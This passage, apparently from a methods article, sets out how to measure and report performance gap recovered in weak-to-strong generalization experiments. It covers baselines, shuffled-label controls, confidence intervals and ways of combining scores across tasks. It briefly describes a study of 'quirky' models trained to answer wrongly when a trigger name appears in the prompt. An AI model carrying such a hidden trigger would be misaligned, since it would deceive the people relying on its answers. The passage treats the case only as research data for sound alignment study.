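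The ceiling should also get as much tuning as the student, with a separate set of labelled examples to choose between settings. Giving every model the same settings, as Guo and Yang did, is simple and avoids deliberately favouring the student, but those settings may still suit one kind of label better than another. Any other advantage, such as more examples, extra training or a better stopping rule, should go to both models. Wen and colleagues' agents found one method, with a PGR of 0.93, that combines the predictions of 16 training runs. Combining runs usually improves accuracy whichever labels the models learned from, so a fair ceiling would combine 16 runs too.

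If a student still beats the ceiling after these checks, the lead is worth reporting in percentage points and in test items, and the researchers should not lower the score to 100%. Clipping scores to between 0% and 100% makes them look more reasonable, but it removes the evidence that something went wrong. On HellaSwag, clipping would have given Guo and Yang's worst student 100% and their best student 0%. Clipping also distorts averages when the only problem is noise. If two runs of a student that truly matches the ceiling score 80% and 120%, their average is 100%, but clipping lowers it to 90%. If two runs of a student that truly matches its supervisor score −20% and 20%, their average is 0%, but clipping raises it to 10%. Anyone who clips should therefore disclose it and report the original values as well.

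## Supervisors close to chance: a precise score that can mislead

Near-chance supervisors don't make PGR unstable in the way that near-peer supervisors do. If the ceiling is high, a supervisor that barely beats guessing makes the gap about as wide as it can be, and a wide gap shrinks the effect of measurement error. Suppose W is 52%, S is 71% and C is 90% on a balanced test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. PGR is 50%, and the standard error of S is about 1.4 points. Dividing by the gap of 38 points turns that into less than 4 percentage points of PGR. (The ceiling does have to be high. On a task too hard for both models, a near-chance supervisor is also a near-peer one.)

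The trouble lies in what the number means, and in differences between training runs, which extra test items do nothing to reduce.

### What the student knew beforehand

PGR counts everything the student can do beyond W as recovered, including what it could do before anyone trained it. The zero-shot baseline, the strong model's score when prompted without any training on the task, shows how much that was. In an invented example, C is 90% and the zero-shot baseline is 75%:

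| Effect of the weak labels | S | Change from zero-shot | PGR if W = 52% | PGR if W = 74% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 70% | −5 | 47% | −25% |
| None | 75% | 0 | 61% | 6% |
| Helpful | 82% | +7 | 79% | 50% |

A student that ignores its near-chance supervisor gets a PGR of 61%. Even the student that the labels made worse gets 47%, which would look like a success. With the better supervisor, PGR clearly separates the three cases.

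Something like the first row happened in the chess experiments of Burns and colleagues. Their models had seen chess games during pretraining, all between players rated 1800 or higher, and the researchers wrote each puzzle in the same format, as a list of moves, so the models could attempt it without further training. Students of much weaker supervisors sometimes did worse than the same model did zero-shot, though they could still beat the supervisor. In some cases, then, training on the weak labels reduced the students' ability, but the near-zero PGRs with the smallest supervisors make it look as if the training had no effect.

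Selecting labels more carefully seems to prevent much of this damage. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the labels about which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when label accuracy was around 60%, but stopped helping at 70% to 80%. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a more elaborate filter, a network that uses the supervisor's internal activations to predict whether each label is correct. On chess puzzles and other tasks, students trained on the labels that passed performed nearly as well as students trained on correct labels. The filter needs correct labels for some related data.

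Burns and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on seven of their language datasets and found that zero-shot accuracy was poor for most model sizes but far higher for the largest. The largest students also had the highest PGRs, so part of the rise in PGR with student size may reflect what the models could already do before fine-tuning.

This is arguably not a flaw, because the experiments are meant to bring out what the strong model knows, and a student that keeps its knowledge despite bad labels has done what the researchers hoped. But if a prompt brings out the same knowledge, the experiment gives no reason to use the supervisor.

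A zero-shot baseline can also strengthen a result. The student models in Goel and colleagues' study started out less accurate than their supervisors. Their average PGR before training would have been −58%, so prior ability alone can't explain the 46% they reached after training.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) includes the zero-shot baseline in its score, "Supervision Gap Recovered". The score compares models trained on easy and on hard examples, both tested on hard ones, and divides the first model's improvement over zero-shot by the second's. The equivalent for weak labels is (S − zero-shot) / (C − zero-shot), which gives −33%, 0% and 47% for the students in the table. This is a better measure of what the labels added, but its denominator approaches zero when the zero-shot baseline is close to the ceiling. That could well happen with strong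 models. In the comparison by Burns and colleagues, prompts with five correctly labelled examples already made the largest models competitive with fine-tuned ones on many tasks.

### The shuffled-label control

A student can beat its zero-shot baseline without learning anything from the labels. Whatever the labels are, training can familiarize it with the answer format or make it use an existing ability more reliably.

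The clearest evidence comes from reinforcement learning. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, includes a case in which random rewards raised a model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. If the performance gap were measured from the untrained model's score, random rewards would therefore recover 74% of it.

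Researchers disagree about the cause, and the gains did not carry over to other model families. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes one group that found the test problems had leaked into the model's training data, and another that found random rewards gave no consistent benefit and sometimes did harm. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) got large gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorized answers can't be the whole explanation. They trained saved copies of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, from different stages of its development. For a copy from late in pretraining, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random rewards only 4.3. For a slightly later copy, which had begun training on more selective data, random rewards added 26.8. The apparent effect of an uninformative supervisor therefore depends heavily on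 the student.

Weak-to-strong experiments mostly use labels rather than rewards, so these figures may not transfer. Researchers can measure the effect directly by shuffling the supervisor's labels among the training examples and training a fresh copy of the strong model on them, with all other settings unchanged. Shuffling preserves the number of labels and the proportion of each answer, but breaks the link between each label and its example. The difference between S and the shuffled-label student's score measures how much the labels' content contributed.

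One student in the table rose from 75% zero-shot to 82% after training on the weak labels. If the shuffled-label student scores 81%, nearly all of that improvement came from the training process rather than the content of the labels. If it scores 60%, training on meaningless labels lowers accuracy, and the real labels added 22 points over shuffled ones even though the student ended only 7 points above zero-shot. The zero-shot comparison is the right one for deciding whether to train on the weak labels at all.

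The idea comes from work on probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations to find out what information the activations contain. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) also trained probes on random labels, because a probe might succeed by learning the task itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the resulting measure, selectivity, as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes on 13 models scored 69% to 91% on a three-way task with real labels and averaged 33.2% with shuffled ones, almost exactly chance. A fine-tuned student's score may not fall that far, because the student may have been able to do the task before fine-tuning.

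The shuffle needs repeating, because a single random arrangement can raise or lower the score by chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses ten shuffles across three model seeds. Researchers can also choose what the shuffle preserves. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels only among states at the same position in a model's reasoning. Each position keeps its success rate, so recognizing positions gives the probe no advantage over the shuffled control. A weak-to-strong version could shuffle labels among answers of similar length. If the supervisor had only been favouring long answers, students trained on the real and the shuffled labels would then score about the same.

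A different control keeps the labels' accuracy the same and randomizes only the errors. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses it to test whether Llama models, prompted with many labelled examples, simply tolerate noise. The models did substantially better with their own labels than with equally accurate labels containing random errors, so noise tolerance does not explain how well their own labels worked.

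### Runs on either side of chance

If labels on a balanced yes-or-no task are right exactly half the time and their errors are random, they contain no information about the correct answers. A student may still sort the questions into two groups, such as true and false statements, because it learned the difference in pretraining. Chance variation in the labels and the random seed then determines which group it answers with "yes". If W is 50% and C is 90%, a run that assigns "yes" to the correct group might score 80%, for a PGR of 75%. A run that swaps the groups would score 20%, for a PGR of −75%, although it has learned the same distinction. If half the runs swap them, the average PGR is 0, the same as for students that guess.

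More training runs would reveal this, but a larger test set wouldn't. The runs have to differ in more than the student's seed, because students trained on the same weak labels also share those labels' accidental bias towards one answer. Researchers should therefore retrain the supervisor too, or give it different examples to label.

The ambiguity disappears quickly as the supervisor's accuracy rises above chance. Suppose a student already separates the two groups perfectly and needs the labels only to learn which name belongs to which group. With 2,500 labels and random errors, the share of correct labels has a standard error of one percentage point. A supervisor with 52% accuracy then has a 98% chance of leading the student to name the groups correctly. At 51% accuracy the chance is 84%, and at 50% it is even, however many labels the supervisor produces.

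A student can learn from a supervisor whose accuracy is close to chance. Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove this for a simplified model in which the supervisor's accuracy approaches chance. The student's accuracy approaches 100% if it has enough weak labels, but also approaches chance if it has too few. The student in their model can copy the supervisor exactly, so its success isn't merely due to being unable to reproduce the supervisor's errors.

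Experiments with noisy rewards show a similar threshold, as well as large differences between models. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with no reversals. It learned nothing when 50% were reversed, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) explains the threshold with a quantity called J, the share of correct answers a checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In the paper's analysis, the model improves if J is positive, gets worse if J is negative, and drifts without direction if J is zero. The paper's experiments on Python programming reproduced the boundary at zero.

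Drift can move individual runs far from where they started. Mao and colleagues' average gain of 26.8 points with random rewards came mainly from four of eight runs, which rose from 13.5% to between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve copies of the model from the same stage of training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. In another of their experiments, the best of 16 runs reached 80.0%, while the average gain was 4.5 points. Researchers should plot every seed, because the average is a poor summary of such results and the best run is a worse one.

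Scarce supervision can have the same effect as inaccurate supervision. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) varied the amount of supervision and at first found a plateau with one seed per setting, but the plateau disappeared when the results were averaged over three seeds. The standard deviation between seeds reached 9.4 points at the lower amounts of supervision and at most 4.4 at the higher amounts. Two of the 24 runs failed to learn, both at the lower amounts.

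Complete reversals are probably rarer for language models than the 80% and 20% example implies, because words such as "true" and "false" already have meanings for them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* tests a method in which a model gradually revises an initial set of labels. Starting from random labels gave about the same average accuracy as starting from correct ones, with slightly more variation. Reversals should be more likely when the answers have arbitrary names.

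Unlabelled data alone can't determine the direction. Li and Cai construct two situations with identical questions and identical supervisor predictions but opposite correct answers. Training on one supervisor's labels increases squared error by 1 in one situation and reduces it by 3 in the other, and no procedure can distinguish them without some correct labels. Very few may be enough, since eleven labelled questions would distinguish a student with 80% accuracy from one with 20% about 99% of the time. Researchers who use correct labels to discard or reverse the bad runs could therefore report a PGR of 75% for a supervisor that contributed nothing.

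Before interpreting PGR, experimenters should test whether the supervisor beats chance. A score of 52% on 1,000 balanced questions doesn't establish that, since guessing would do at least as well about one time in nine. An 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 52%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 3,900 questions. More are needed if the test includes several answers to the same question, because those results aren't independent. Experimenters can use the examples that the supervisor labelled for the student, since there are often more of them and the correct answers are usually available. It's simpler to avoid the problem by choosing a supervisor that is better than random, as Anthropic's researchers did.

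### A respectable score for a poor student

Even when the supervisor beats chance and the runs agree, the student may not be good enough to use. If C is 90% and the supervisor guesses on yes-or-no questions, a student with a PGR of 50% still gets three in ten wrong. It would need a PGR of 87.5% to reach 85% accuracy, which a student with an 80% accurate supervisor reaches at a PGR of 50%.

Chance-corrected accuracy makes this easier to see. It rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1:

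chance-corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

With chance at 50%, the correction turns an accuracy of 70% into 40%. It also helps to identify near-chance supervisors on different kinds of tasks. An accuracy of 52% becomes 4% on yes-or-no questions but 36% on questions with four equally likely options, where it reflects considerable knowledge. The similarity measure of Goel and colleagues has the same form, with agreement in place of accuracy.

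On a balanced yes-or-no task, chance-corrected accuracy equals J. A supervisor with 52% accuracy has a J of 0.04, and one with 75% accuracy has a J of 0.5. Gupta and Joshi note that when errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, they multiply the reward signal by J. In that case, the 75% supervisor's signal is 12.5 times as strong as the 52% supervisor's, although its accuracy is only about 1.44 times as high.

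The correction leaves PGR itself unchanged, as any shift or rescaling of all three scores does:

| Measure | W | S | C | Gain | Gap | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52% | 71% | 90% | 19 | 38 | 50% |
| Chance-corrected accuracy | 4% | 42% | 80% | 38 | 76 | 50% |

This holds only if chance is the same for all three models, so they have to answer the same questions in the same format. Correcting only some of the scores would change PGR and make it meaningless.

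When the supervisor is exactly at chance, its corrected score is 0, and PGR is the student's corrected score divided by the ceiling's. A student at 70% with a ceiling of 90% then has a PGR of 40/80, or 50%, whether it learned from the labels, could already answer the questions, or benefited from a lucky random seed.

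## Calculating a confidence interval for the score

A PGR varies by chance with the choice of test items and the training seeds of the student, the ceiling model and the supervisor. Changing the supervisor's seed changes both its own score and the labels it gives the student. A confidence interval can account for all of this variation, but not for systematic problems such as a badly tuned ceiling model or a student that could already do the task.

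### The variance formula

The formula comes from working out how a small error in each score affects PGR. If the student's measured score is too high by *e*, the gain is too large by *e*, and PGR rises by *e* / gap. If the ceiling is too high by *e*, the gap is too large, and PGR falls by about PGR × *e* / gap. If the supervisor's score is too high by *e*, the gain and the gap both shrink, and PGR falls by about (1 − PGR) × *e* / gap.

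The variance of an estimate is its standard error squared. When errors are independent, their variances add, each multiplied by the square of its effect on PGR:

var(PGR) ≈ [var(S) + (1 − PGR)² var(W) + PGR² var(C)] / gap²

The square root is the standard error of PGR, and an approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. This is the delta method, a first-order approximation that treats PGR as changing in proportion to each error.

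Each of the three variances has a part from the test items and a part from the seeds. For an accuracy *p* on *n* independent items, the first part is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The second is the squared standard deviation between seeds, divided by the number of seeds. (Adding the two counts a little of the noise twice, so the total is slightly too large.)

The Llama student that Le and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3 had a PGR of 32.2%, with a gap of 5.31 points, 915 test pairs and three seeds. The formula gives a standard error of 33 percentage points from the test items and 10 from the seeds, which combine to 35. PGRs of zero and 65% are therefore both within one standard error of the measured value.

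The formula needs a correction for the supervisor's seed, because a supervisor that scores higher by chance usually produces a better student. If each extra point in W adds *b* points to S, PGR changes by (*b* − (1 − PGR)) / gap for each extra point in W. This change is zero when *b* equals 1 − PGR. Treating the errors in W and S as independent overstates the effect of the supervisor's seed if *b* is between zero and 2(1 − PGR).

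Researchers can measure the effect directly by training several supervisors, each with its own students. For each supervisor, they subtract (1 − PGR) times the supervisor's score from its students' average score. The variance of these values, divided by the number of supervisors, replaces the seed parts of var(S) and var(W).

### Error bars that treat two scores as exact

Published error bars for PGR can leave out most of this uncertainty. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained students on labels from one or several supervisors. When a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model supervised Qwen-7B on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, they reported a student accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 and a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042.

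The supervisor's accuracy was 0.685 and the ceiling 0.898, both printed without error bars, so the gap was 0.213. Dividing the student's error of 0.009 by 0.213 gives 0.042, which is the error on the PGR. Cui and colleagues therefore scaled the student's error and treated W and C as exact. The same division reproduces the PGR errors for three of the other four single supervisors to within rounding. For the fourth, GPT2-Large, the printed error is slightly smaller than the division gives, so it can't include any added uncertainty from W and C either.

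The ± is also a standard deviation over three seeds, as the paper states, not a standard error, so it describes how much single runs vary. The standard error of the three-run average is smaller by a factor of √3, which makes it about 2.4 percentage points of PGR. Three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, so a 95% interval has to extend 4.3 standard errors either side of the average instead of 1.96. That is about 10 percentage points either side, counting only the variation between the student's seeds.

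The test had 1,000 items. If the three models' errors are independent, the items contribute a standard error of 7.6 percentage points, more than three times as much as the student's seeds. Combining the two gives a standard error of 8.0 points and a 95% interval of roughly 26% to 58%, without accounting for the seeds of the supervisor and the ceiling. A reader who took ± 0.042 to be a standard error would calculate a 95% interval of about 34% to 50%.

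Ignoring the uncertainty in the supervisor and ceiling scores matters more when the gap between them is narrow. In a second task, the models picked out details such as times and restaurant names from requests to a home assistant. The ceiling was 0.748, and a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT supervisor scored 0.665. One student's standard deviation was again 0.009, but with a gap of only 0.083 it became ± 0.103 in PGR. Another student scored 0.660 ± 0.059, for a PGR of −0.066 ± 0.715. Even this wide error is calculated as if the gap were known exactly.

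In *Ratios*, Franz (2007) calls it the "zero-variance" method when researchers treat a denominator as exact. His simulations show that this method can produce intervals that miss the true ratio far too often. Clear labelling would at least let readers notice the problem. In an author checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), researchers are asked to state which kinds of variation an error bar covers, how they calculated it, and whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error.

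### Models tested on the same items

The same test items tend to be hard for all three models, so a test that happens to be easy raises W, S and C together. This changes PGR much less than three independent errors would. For comparing two models, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using this correlation by calculating the standard error of the question-by-question differences between their scores. He calls the gain in precision "free" because it needs no new data.

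PGR involves three models, so the quantity to calculate for each item is

s − (1 − PGR) w − PGR × c

where s, w and c are 1 if the student, supervisor or ceiling model answered that item correctly and 0 if not. If there are several seeds, each is the fraction of runs that got the item right. The quantity averages exactly zero over the test. Its standard deviation, divided by √*n* and then by the gap, is the part of PGR's standard error that comes from the items.

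In a hypothetical test of 1,000 items, the supervisor answers 60% correctly, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, so PGR is 50%.

| Models that answered correctly | Items | Quantity for each item |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 550 | 0 |
| Student and ceiling | 170 | +0.5 |
| Ceiling only | 160 | −0.5 |
| None | 60 | 0 |
| Supervisor and student | 20 | +0.5 |
| Supervisor and ceiling | 20 | −1 |
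| Supervisor only | 10 | −0.5 |
| Student only | 10 | +1 |

The 610 items on which all three models agree contribute nothing. The standard deviation is 0.35, and the standard error of PGR is 3.7 percentage points. It would be 5.5 points if the errors were independent.

If the three models have similar accuracies and every pair has the same correlation *r* between item scores, pairing multiplies the variance by 1 − *r*. A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces the standard error by 29%. Calculating *r* requires the item-by-item results, so researchers should publish them along with the accuracies.

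Items that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, make the score less precise. Miller found that accounting for such groups raised the standard error on DROP, a reading test, from 0.44 to 1.34. For PGR, researchers can add up the per-item quantity within each group, square each total, sum the squares, take the square root, and divide by *n* and by the gap. Burns and colleagues would need this calculation for their language tasks, because they turned each multiple-choice question into several yes-or-no items.

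### The ImageNet scores

In the ImageNet experiment, the ResNet-50 student had a PGR of 57.8%, while the more accurate ViT-B/8 student had a PGR of 41.5%. Burns and colleagues tested all the models on the same 10,000 images and reported the scores without error bars.

Each accuracy has a standard error of about half a point. For the ResNet student, the three errors combine to 0.60 points, and dividing by the gap of 7.1 points gives the score a standard error of 8.4 percentage points. For the ViT student, the errors combine to 0.59 points, but the gap is 18.3 points, so the score's standard error is only 3.2 percentage points.

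The two PGRs differ by about 16 percentage points. The standard error of this difference would be 9.0 points if the PGRs were independent, but it falls to 8.5 because both students have the same supervisor, AlexNet, and an error in its score moves both PGRs in the same direction. The 95% interval for the difference runs from just below zero to 33 points, so on these assumptions it isn't clear that the ResNet student's PGR is higher.

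A paired analysis would probably show that the two PGRs differ, if the only uncertainty considered is from the sample of test images. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of models, the standard errors of the two PGRs fall to 6.0 and 2.3, and the interval for their difference is 4 to 28 percentage points. Even a correlation of 0.06 would exclude zero, and image classifiers' errors are usually much more correlated than that. To do the calculation properly, researchers would divide each student's per-item quantity by that student's gap, subtract one student's value from the other's for each image, and calculate the standard error of these differences.

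Differences between training runs can also add uncertainty. The supervisor was an existing model, so it has no seed to vary, and linear classifiers on frozen networks usually change little when retrained. But if retraining changed the ResNet student's accuracy by half a percentage point, its PGR would change by 7 percentage points.

### Planning the number of items and runs

The formula can also be used to calculate how many test items are needed for a given standard error. If all three accuracies are near 80% and PGR is near 50%, each accuracy has a variance of 0.16/*n*. The weights in the formula add up to 1.5, so the variance of PGR is 0.24 / (*n* × gap²). A standard error of 10 percentage points therefore requires 24 / gap² items, with the gap written as a fraction.

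| Gap | Items, independent errors | Items, correlation of 0.5 | Runs of each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 600 | 300 | 1 |
| 10 points | 2,400 | 1,200 | 1 |
| 5 points | 9,600 | 4,800 | 3 |
| 2 points | 60,000 | 30,000 | 19 |
| 1 point | 240,000 | 120,000 | 74 |

The last column gives the number of training runs needed to reduce the error from seeds alone to 10 percentage points, if scores vary between seeds by 0.7 points. This variation is close to what Le and colleagues found for their Llama supervisor and student on HelpSteer3. If items and seeds each contribute 10 percentage points of error, the total error is about 14 points. Researchers should train each model at least three times, even when the table lists one run, because a single run can't show how much runs vary.

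A standard error of 10 percentage points is not very precise, since the 95% interval around a score of 50% runs from about 30% to 70%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items and runs, so when the performance gap between the weak and strong models is only one or two points, switching to a pair with a larger gap almost always takes less work.

Miller suggests that new tests should contain at least 1,000 questions, which under his assumptions is enough to detect a three-point difference between two models. With 1,000 questions, the gap must be at least 15 points to keep the standard error of PGR to 10 percentage points, or at least 11 points if the correlation is 0.5.

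If the models sample their answers, the same model may get a question right once and wrong the next time, so asking each question several times also reduces the variance of its score. In Miller's example, four answers per question halve the variance, but no number of answers can remove more than two-thirds of it. He advises against making the sampling less random to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour being measured and can increase the variance.

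### Fieller's interval

The first-order formula fails when the gap is small compared with its own standard error, because PGR then no longer changes in proportion to the errors. E. C. Fieller addressed the same problem in a 1940 paper on measuring the strength of insulin. In such measurements, researchers gave animals different doses and divided by the slope of a line relating dose to response. Two years later, Irwin explained in *On the Calculation of the Error of Biological Assays* that the limits on the result are infinite if the slope can't be distinguished from zero, because an experiment in which different doses have no clearly different effects can't reveal a drug's strength. The approximate formula then in common use still gave finite limits, which Irwin thought could be extremely misleading.

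For PGR, the gap takes the place of the slope. Fieller's method tests every possible value of PGR and keeps those that the data don't reject. If *r* is the true PGR, then S − (1 − *r*)W − *r*C should be zero apart from random error. So *r* belongs to the 95% set if

[S − (1 − *r*)W − *r*C]² ≤ 1.96² × [var(S) + (1 − *r*)² var(W) + *r*² var(C)]

Nothing here is divided by the gap, so the test works even if the gap is zero. For paired items, the second bracket becomes the variance of the average of s − (1 − *r*)w − *r*c. (With very few seeds, a larger number has to replace 1.96, as in the three-seed example above.)

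von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, restate Fieller's solution. In terms of the gain and the gap, it needs three quantities:

a = gap² − 1.96² var(gap)

b = gain × gap − 1.96² cov(gain, gap)

d = gain² − 1.96² var(gain)

The limits are [b ± √(b² − ad)] / a. When the three scores have independent errors, var(gap) is var(C) + var(W), var(gain) is var(S) + var(W), and their covariance is var(W).

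If a is positive, the gap differs significantly from zero and the set is an ordinary interval between the two limits. If a is negative, the set is unbounded and contains every number except those between the two limits or, if the square root has no real value, every number.

For a very large *r*, the left side of the test is almost entirely *r* times the gap, so testing *r* amounts to testing whether the gap is zero. If the data can't rule out a gap of zero, they can't rule out any very large PGR, positive or negative.

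Four published results show the possible outcomes. The calculations use the rounded accuracies and treat the errors as independent. The HelpSteer3 calculations include variation across seeds, while the others include only variation across test items.

| Student | PGR | Gap ÷ its standard error | First-order 95% interval | Fieller 95% set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 58% | 10.3 | 41% to 74% | 41% to 75% |
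| Llama on HelpSteer3 | 32% | 2.6 | −36% to 101% | −106% to 110% |
| Plain Llama3-8B on GSM8K | −240% | 0.8 | −985% to 505% | below −3% or above 211% |
| Reweighted Llama3-8B on GSM8K | 80% | 0.8 | −151% to 311% | every value |

The two methods agree on ImageNet. On HelpSteer3 the gap is significant, but Fieller's interval is 50% wider than the other method's and extends much further below the estimate than above it. A symmetric ± can't show this asymmetry, and *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* warns in its checklist against using symmetric error bars for asymmetric distributions.

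The third row makes sense, although it looks strange. Its student, trained by Guo and Yang, scored clearly below both the supervisor and the ceiling, and the data don't establish which of those two is better. If the ceiling is better, PGR is negative, and if the supervisor is better, PGR is far above 100%. No value between 0% and 100% is therefore compatible with the data, but the first-order interval includes that whole range.

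The three scores in the last row are too close together for the experiment to provide any information about PGR. The accuracies are still usable, and so is the gain of 0.8 points, which has a standard error of about 1.3.

The accuracy of the simple first-order formula depends on *k*, the ratio of the gap to its standard error. If PGR is 50% and the three scores have equal, independent errors, the first-order interval extends 170/*k* percentage points on either side, and Fieller's extends 170/√(*k*² − 3.84). At *k* = 10, both extend 17 points. At *k* = 3 they extend 57 and 75 points, and at *k* = 2 they extend 85 and 426. When *k* is below 1.96, Fieller's set is unbounded.

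Irwin cites a British Standard from 1940 that required the exact method unless the slope was more than 7.75 times its standard error. Every row of the planning table above exceeds this threshold, because a standard error of 10 percentage points at a PGR of 50% implies a *k* of 8.7. But Irwin thought that anyone who checked the rule might as well use the exact formula, and with a computer there is even less reason not to.

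Franz describes a theorem by Gleser and Hwang about methods that always give finite confidence limits for a ratio. Any such method can have a true confidence level far below its stated level, unless something guarantees that the true ratio can't be extreme. PGR has no such guarantee when the gap might be zero, so researchers who use one of these methods to avoid the inconvenience of unbounded sets may report a confidence level that is far too high.

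If researchers report only the results with finite intervals, those intervals can contain the true PGR much less than 95% of the time. Fieller's 95% is an average over all experiments, and the unbounded sets raise that average because they are so wide. A result with an unbounded set should therefore stay in the table, marked as unbounded, with its three scores.

### Resampling items and seeds together

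Formulas for the confidence interval become awkward when there are several supervisors, each with several students, and the items come in groups. The bootstrap avoids these formulas by treating the collected results as the whole population and repeatedly drawing new samples from them. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average but accepts it for complicated estimates or sampling schemes. The procedure for PGR is as follows.

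1. Record whether each run of each model answered each test item correctly, and which supervisor each student learned from.
2. Draw as many items as the test contains, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Use the same draw for every model, which preserves the pairing. If the items come in groups, draw whole groups.
3. Draw supervisors with replacement. For each one drawn, draw from its own students with replacement, so that students stay with the supervisor whose labels they learned from. Draw the ceiling runs separately.
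4. Average the scores over the drawn items and runs to get new values of W, S and C, and record the gain and the gap.
5. Repeat this several thousand times.

If all the resampled gaps are well above zero, researchers can divide each resampled gain by its gap, sort the results, and use the range of the middle 95% as the interval. But with only three seeds of a model, resampling makes the standard error from those seeds about 18% too small, because the average of three resampled runs varies less around the original average than the average of three new runs would around the true mean. The variance formula, which uses a larger multiplier when there are few seeds, is safer in that case.

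This interval is unreliable when the gap is near zero. In the GSM8K experiment of Guo and Yang, roughly one resample in five would have a gap of zero or less. PGR changes sign as the gap crosses zero, so the sorted list mixes very good results with very bad ones. The interval, which is the middle 95% of the list, is also always finite, so the Gleser-Hwang theorem applies. Taking more resamples doesn't help, because the ratio has no finite variance to estimate.

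The remedy is to avoid dividing the resampled gains by the resampled gaps. For each candidate ratio *r*, the researchers calculate gain − *r* × gap in every resample and keep *r* if the middle 95% of those values includes zero. This is Fieller's test with the bootstrap in place of the variance formula, and it gives an unbounded set when the resamples can't rule out a gap of zero. The method follows a general construction by von Luxburg and Franz, who prove that the resulting set is as reliable as the intervals used for each *r*.

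A cruder method needs only two ordinary intervals. It divides every value in a 97.5% interval for the gain by every value in a 97.5% interval for the gap. The result contains the true PGR at least 95% of the time, and it is unbounded if the interval for the gap includes zero. It is wider than necessary because the method ignores the fact that the supervisor's score, W, appears in both the gain and the gap. For the ResNet student on ImageNet, it gives 29% to 102%, compared with 41% to 75% from Fieller's method.

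## Combining scores across tasks and choosing among runs

Most papers test a method on several tasks and report one combined PGR, often for the best of many versions of the method. How researchers combine the scores and choose the version can change the result by more than the uncertainty in any single score, and a confidence interval for one PGR doesn't account for either choice.

### Averages of ratios and ratios of averages

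Researchers can calculate a PGR for each task and average the results, or they can add up the gains and the gaps first and divide once. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015) traces the names for these two methods to a 1934 paper by the statistician Udny Yule, who was comparing death rates in England and Wales in 1901 and 1931. For PGR on *n* tasks they are

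average of ratios = (1/*n*) × Σ (gain / gap)

ratio of averages = Σ gain / Σ gap

The two can differ greatly, as in the results of *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023). Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. In questions about who wrote a book, for example, the model learned to accept any author with the right first name if Bob was in the prompt. They then trained probes on the models' activations for Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones, to find out whether the activations still revealed the correct answer when the output was wrong.

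This experiment has no weak supervisor or strong student, so it uses an adapted version of PGR. The floor, which replaces W, is the AUROC of a probe that learned Bob's labels. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe that learned the correct labels in Alice's contexts.

On the authors dataset, the floor and the ceiling both round to 0.64, so the gap is less than 0.01. PGR ranges from −23.80 to 5.38, depending on the type of probe. If the gap were 0.005, those two scores would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.52 and 0.67, an unremarkable range. These PGRs already use AUROCs averaged over all the models, so that averaging wasn't enough to make them stable.

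The table compares three types of probe. Logistic regression on contrast pairs takes as input the activations for both possible answers to each question. Difference in means uses the direction between the average activation for true statements and the average for false ones. CRC uses no labels and finds the direction along which statements and their negations differ most.

| Probe | PGR on authors | Ratio of averages | Average of ratios | Median | Average of ratios without authors and capitals |
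|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | −2.76 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Difference in means | 5.38 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| CRC | −19.47 | 0.54 | −2.05 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

Mallen and colleagues report the ratio of averages. The last three columns are calculated from their scores on each of 11 datasets. The capitals dataset, which covers whether cities are regional capitals, also has a small gap, from 0.89 to 0.93.

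They average first because PGR's denominator is noisy. They also say they are more interested in the PGR of the whole population than in the average PGR over datasets or models. Averaging first seems right for their data. An average of ratios would have ranked difference in means as the best of the three probes, only because it had a PGR of 5.38 on a dataset with almost no performance gap.

A dataset with a small gap has a large influence on the average of ratios. If a dataset's gap is 0.005, an extra 0.01 of AUROC on it raises the 11-dataset average by 0.18. The same improvement on the squaring dataset, where the gap is 0.56, raises the average by less than 0.002. With the ratio of averages, an extra 0.01 raises the score by the same amount on every dataset. Methods tested on the same tasks, with the same floors and ceilings, therefore rank in order of their average score, as long as the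 gaps add up to a positive number.

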